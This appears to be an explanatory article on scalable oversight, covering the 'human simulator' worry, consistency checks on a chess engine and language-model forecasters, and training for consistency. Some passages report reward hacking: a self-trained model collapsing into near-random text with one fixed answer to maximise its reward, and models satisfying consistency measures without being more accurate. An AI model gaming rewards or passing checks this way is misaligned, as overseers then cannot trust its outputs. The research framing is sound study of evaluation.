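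The strongest argument against the inference is that a system can learn to report what a person would believe instead of what is true. Burns and colleagues take this worry from theoretical work by Paul Christiano and others, who call such a system a human simulator. Its answers match those of a truthful system wherever people are right. A sandwiching test can expose a system that reports the weak judge's beliefs, because the hidden answers are better than the judge's, but it can't expose one that reports the experts' beliefs. Such a system correctly answers every question the experts got right, and goes wrong only on questions beyond their knowledge, which the test doesn't include.

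Language models train on enormous amounts of expert writing, so a student with a weak supervisor may do better than its labels by relying on what it has read experts say. The image-recognition test partly addresses this concern. Its students had never trained on labeled images, so they could not have learned the categories that way, and they still did better than their supervisor. But people can easily recognize the objects in those images, so even this test stayed within human knowledge.

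Another experiment supports the worry more directly. Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, so the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the loss that lets students keep their own answers, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%. Students normally have trouble predicting a small model's mistakes, which seems to explain much of their success. A system trained on human writing would probably have far less trouble predicting what people think.

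A commenter on Cotra's proposal compared the situation to a business owner who knows no law and hires a lawyer who doesn't know what the business needs. The commenter argued that people have been in that position for centuries, and that an owner who also knows the law still gets a much better contract. Cotra agreed that work that only looks good is a major danger, but expected attempts at sandwiching to help researchers find ways around it.

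More experiments of this kind can't distinguish a truthful system from one that reports expert opinion, because both would produce the favorable trends. A better test would use questions on which the experts agreed and were wrong. One example is the old chess rule that a rook defending against a queen must stay close to its king. Before computers disproved the rule, researchers could have asked a strong player to judge a debate about it, with one debater able to calculate the ending. If the debate had convinced the player that the rule was wrong, the method would have taught an expert something that experts didn't know.

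To run such a test now, researchers would need a result too recent for the systems to have read about, and a system able to work it out independently. They would also need something other than expert opinion to establish the answer, such as a proof that a program can check, an experiment or a patient's later outcome. Many of the judgments for which people want scalable oversight, such as whether a plan is wise or a large program is safe to run, can't be checked in these ways. For those, researchers would still have to extrapolate beyond expert level.

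## Consistency checks: finding errors without knowing the right answer

A *consistency check* tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true together. It can reveal errors even when nobody knows which answers are right. Suppose a forecasting system gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so we can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without consulting an expert or waiting for the final result.

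Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. Let f(x) be the system's answer to input x. P is a relation between inputs that people can verify, and Q is a relation that the true answers must then satisfy. The system is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the example, P is "the first event can't happen without the second", and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". A single violation proves that the system made an error, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong, or whether both are.

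### Four checks on a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the expected result.
- **Recommended move:** the same holds if the player makes the move Leela considers best.
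- **Mirrored position:** if the two sides swap positions, they also swap chances.
- **Rotated board:** without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter in chess, so rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

The first three checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games. The last used 200,000 randomly generated positions, each compared with rotated and reflected versions of itself. The table shows how often Leela's ratings differed by more than a given amount.

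| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Small differences in Leela's ratings mean little, but a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the whole scale. Leela's rating changed by more than that in about 180 of the rotated positions and after about 120 of its own recommended moves.

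In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After the move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now checkmate. People can also find out which rating was wrong here by playing out the checkmate. Like KataGo's weakness to the ring attack, such a blunder barely affects a program's win rate unless opponents exploit it.

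More search helped, but slowly. With eight times as much search, differences above 0.05 after a recommended move fell from 19.5% to 6.5% of cases, and differences above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. Fluri and colleagues also looked for errors deliberately, using a program that repeatedly altered and combined the positions with the largest differences. In 50,000 positions, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of cases, while three runs of the program found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore weak evidence about the worst ones.

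Consistency is also a poor measure of playing strength. An engine that rated every position a draw would pass all four checks. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural network and one with an older, handcrafted evaluation function, giving each enough search to score about 50% against Leela. The neural version's rating changed by more than 0.25 after the recommended move in 5.1% of positions, compared with 1.6% for the older version. When both had the same amount of search, the older version was much weaker, but its rating changed that much in 4.4% of positions, still slightly less often than the neural version's.

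### Forecasts a trader could exploit

Forecasting suits this method because the correct answers aren't known until later. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's were in 52.6%. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail at first but no longer did so after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

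*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured such contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each and will trade at matching prices. For 60 cents each, a trader sells the forecaster two tickets, one on each candidate, that pay $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins.

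Their measure uses a market in which prices move as people trade. If p is the probability of an event and q the probability of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p + q = 1. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, V is about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the total is also off by 10 points, but V is about 0.057, because an error matters more when a forecaster is nearly certain. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed more than half of these checks.

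After the events had resolved, Paleka and colleagues compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy, measured by the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Across ten types of check, average trading profit had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on prediction-market questions and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The best single check tested whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The check on an event and its opposite had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate.

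Stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting, which probably explains part of the correlation. The models' error rates on a college-level knowledge exam, which did not test forecasting, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than the exam did.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 newer models on stock returns. The test relied on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. Such a combination is called a Dutch book. Each model estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, answering each question in a separate conversation.

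In one case, the stated chance was 40.0% for a small fall, 38.3% for a small rise and 81.7% for either, but the first two add up to only 78.3%. A trader can bet on the fall and on the rise, bet against "either", and make 3.3 cents per dollar of each bet whatever happens, which is 1.1% of the total stake across three equal bets.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by profit and by Brier score gave very similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. The results also depended on how the questions were worded and grouped. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding a remark such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" could increase the profit as much as tenfold. Asking about all 14 ranges at once nearly eliminated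 the profit, so a model can look much more consistent when it sees the related questions together.

Forecasters that can search the web still give inconsistent probabilities. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, its probabilities typically added up to a total about 47 percentage points away from 100%. For an event and its opposite, the total was typically off by about 22 points.

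Another check tests whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable. If a model that starts at 70% usually ends up higher after reasoning, it should have started higher. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether the starting probability predicts the direction of the revision. It shouldn't if the model is responding only to new evidence, but a model that never revises its forecasts would also pass.

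### Contradictions as evidence

Consistency checks don't penalize a system for disagreeing with experts, as long as logic or the rules of a game guarantee the relation being tested. If the relation is instead something experts believe, the check can penalize a system for being right where the experts are wrong. For example, a check that sicker sepsis patients should never get less fluid would penalize a program that had correctly learned that they sometimes should.

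The checks also catch some arbitrary deviation. Suppose an evaluator asks yes-or-no questions in their original form and again in negated form, in separate conversations. If the system contradicts itself on a share c of the pairs, each of those pairs contains one wrong answer, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − c/2

The table applies this to three systems from the first section's example, in which the expert is right 85% of the time. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the expert never contradicts themselves and that errors and flips that were random in that example are also independent between the two forms of a question.

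| System | Contradictory pairs | Accuracy is at most | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the expert | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 18% | 91% | 90% |
| Copy with 22% of answers flipped | 34.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The evaluator can use the check to prove that the spoiled copy is worse than the expert, knowing only the expert's accuracy and without an answer key. But the check ranks the exact copy above the more accurate system. If the spoiled copy flipped both answers in a pair together, its contradictions would disappear and its accuracy would stay the same.

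The same limit applies to people. In *Who Said What*, experts who saw an eye image again repeated their earlier label 70.7% of the time. If each image has one correct label, at least one label in every mismatched pair is wrong, so the experts' accuracy on the images they labeled twice was at most about 85%. A system could be more accurate than that, but this result doesn't show that any system is.

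A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50% passes several checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and rewording a question never changes its answer. A wider set of checks would reveal the problem, for instance by asking about four rival candidates, who would each get a 50% chance of winning, for a total of 200%.

No number of consistency checks can expose false beliefs that are consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) explains that if a set of probabilities passes de Finetti's test, no other test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent, but the beliefs behind them could still be terrible. A system that reports what experts believe instead of what is true could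 also pass if the experts' beliefs are consistent.

Contradictions can therefore show that a system is unreliable, but a lack of them can't show that it is better than the experts.

### Training a system to pass

Developers could train a system to avoid contradictions, but removing a contradiction doesn't necessarily remove the error. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it wrong.

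When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to make related forecasts consistent, the model removed every violation they measured, but its Brier score got 4% worse. Paleka and colleagues got a similar result with a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to eliminate the trader's profit. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program targeted, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a measure could learn to satisfy it without forecasting better.

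Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can eventually make it less accurate. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each math problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched its most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on new problems. On one large set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun producing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward.

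Stopping in time prevents the collapse, but developers need some problems with known answers to find the right moment. Stopping early also doesn't help on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the reward favors the wrong one from the start. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training eventually makes the most likely answer certain, whether it's right or wrong. Developers can add a reward for variety, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a variety reward that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer possible without ever making it the most likely.

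There is still a case for training on consistency. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many language model failures, such as adapting too much to individual users, arise because developers train and evaluate each answer separately. Andrews also favors penalizing incoherence, but only alongside other training signals.

The outcomes of events are one such signal. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, rewarded a small model for accurate forecasts of past events it hadn't seen. Its long-term forecasts also became more consistent, although the training didn't reward consistency.

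Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise groups of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one, rewarding it for both accuracy and consistency. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Without the reward for consistency, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, not significantly different from 9.3%, but far more contradictions remained. When they instead withheld the reasoning, contradictions fell almost as much, but the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The gain in accuracy therefore came mostly from the evidence in the reasoning, not from making the forecasts consistent.
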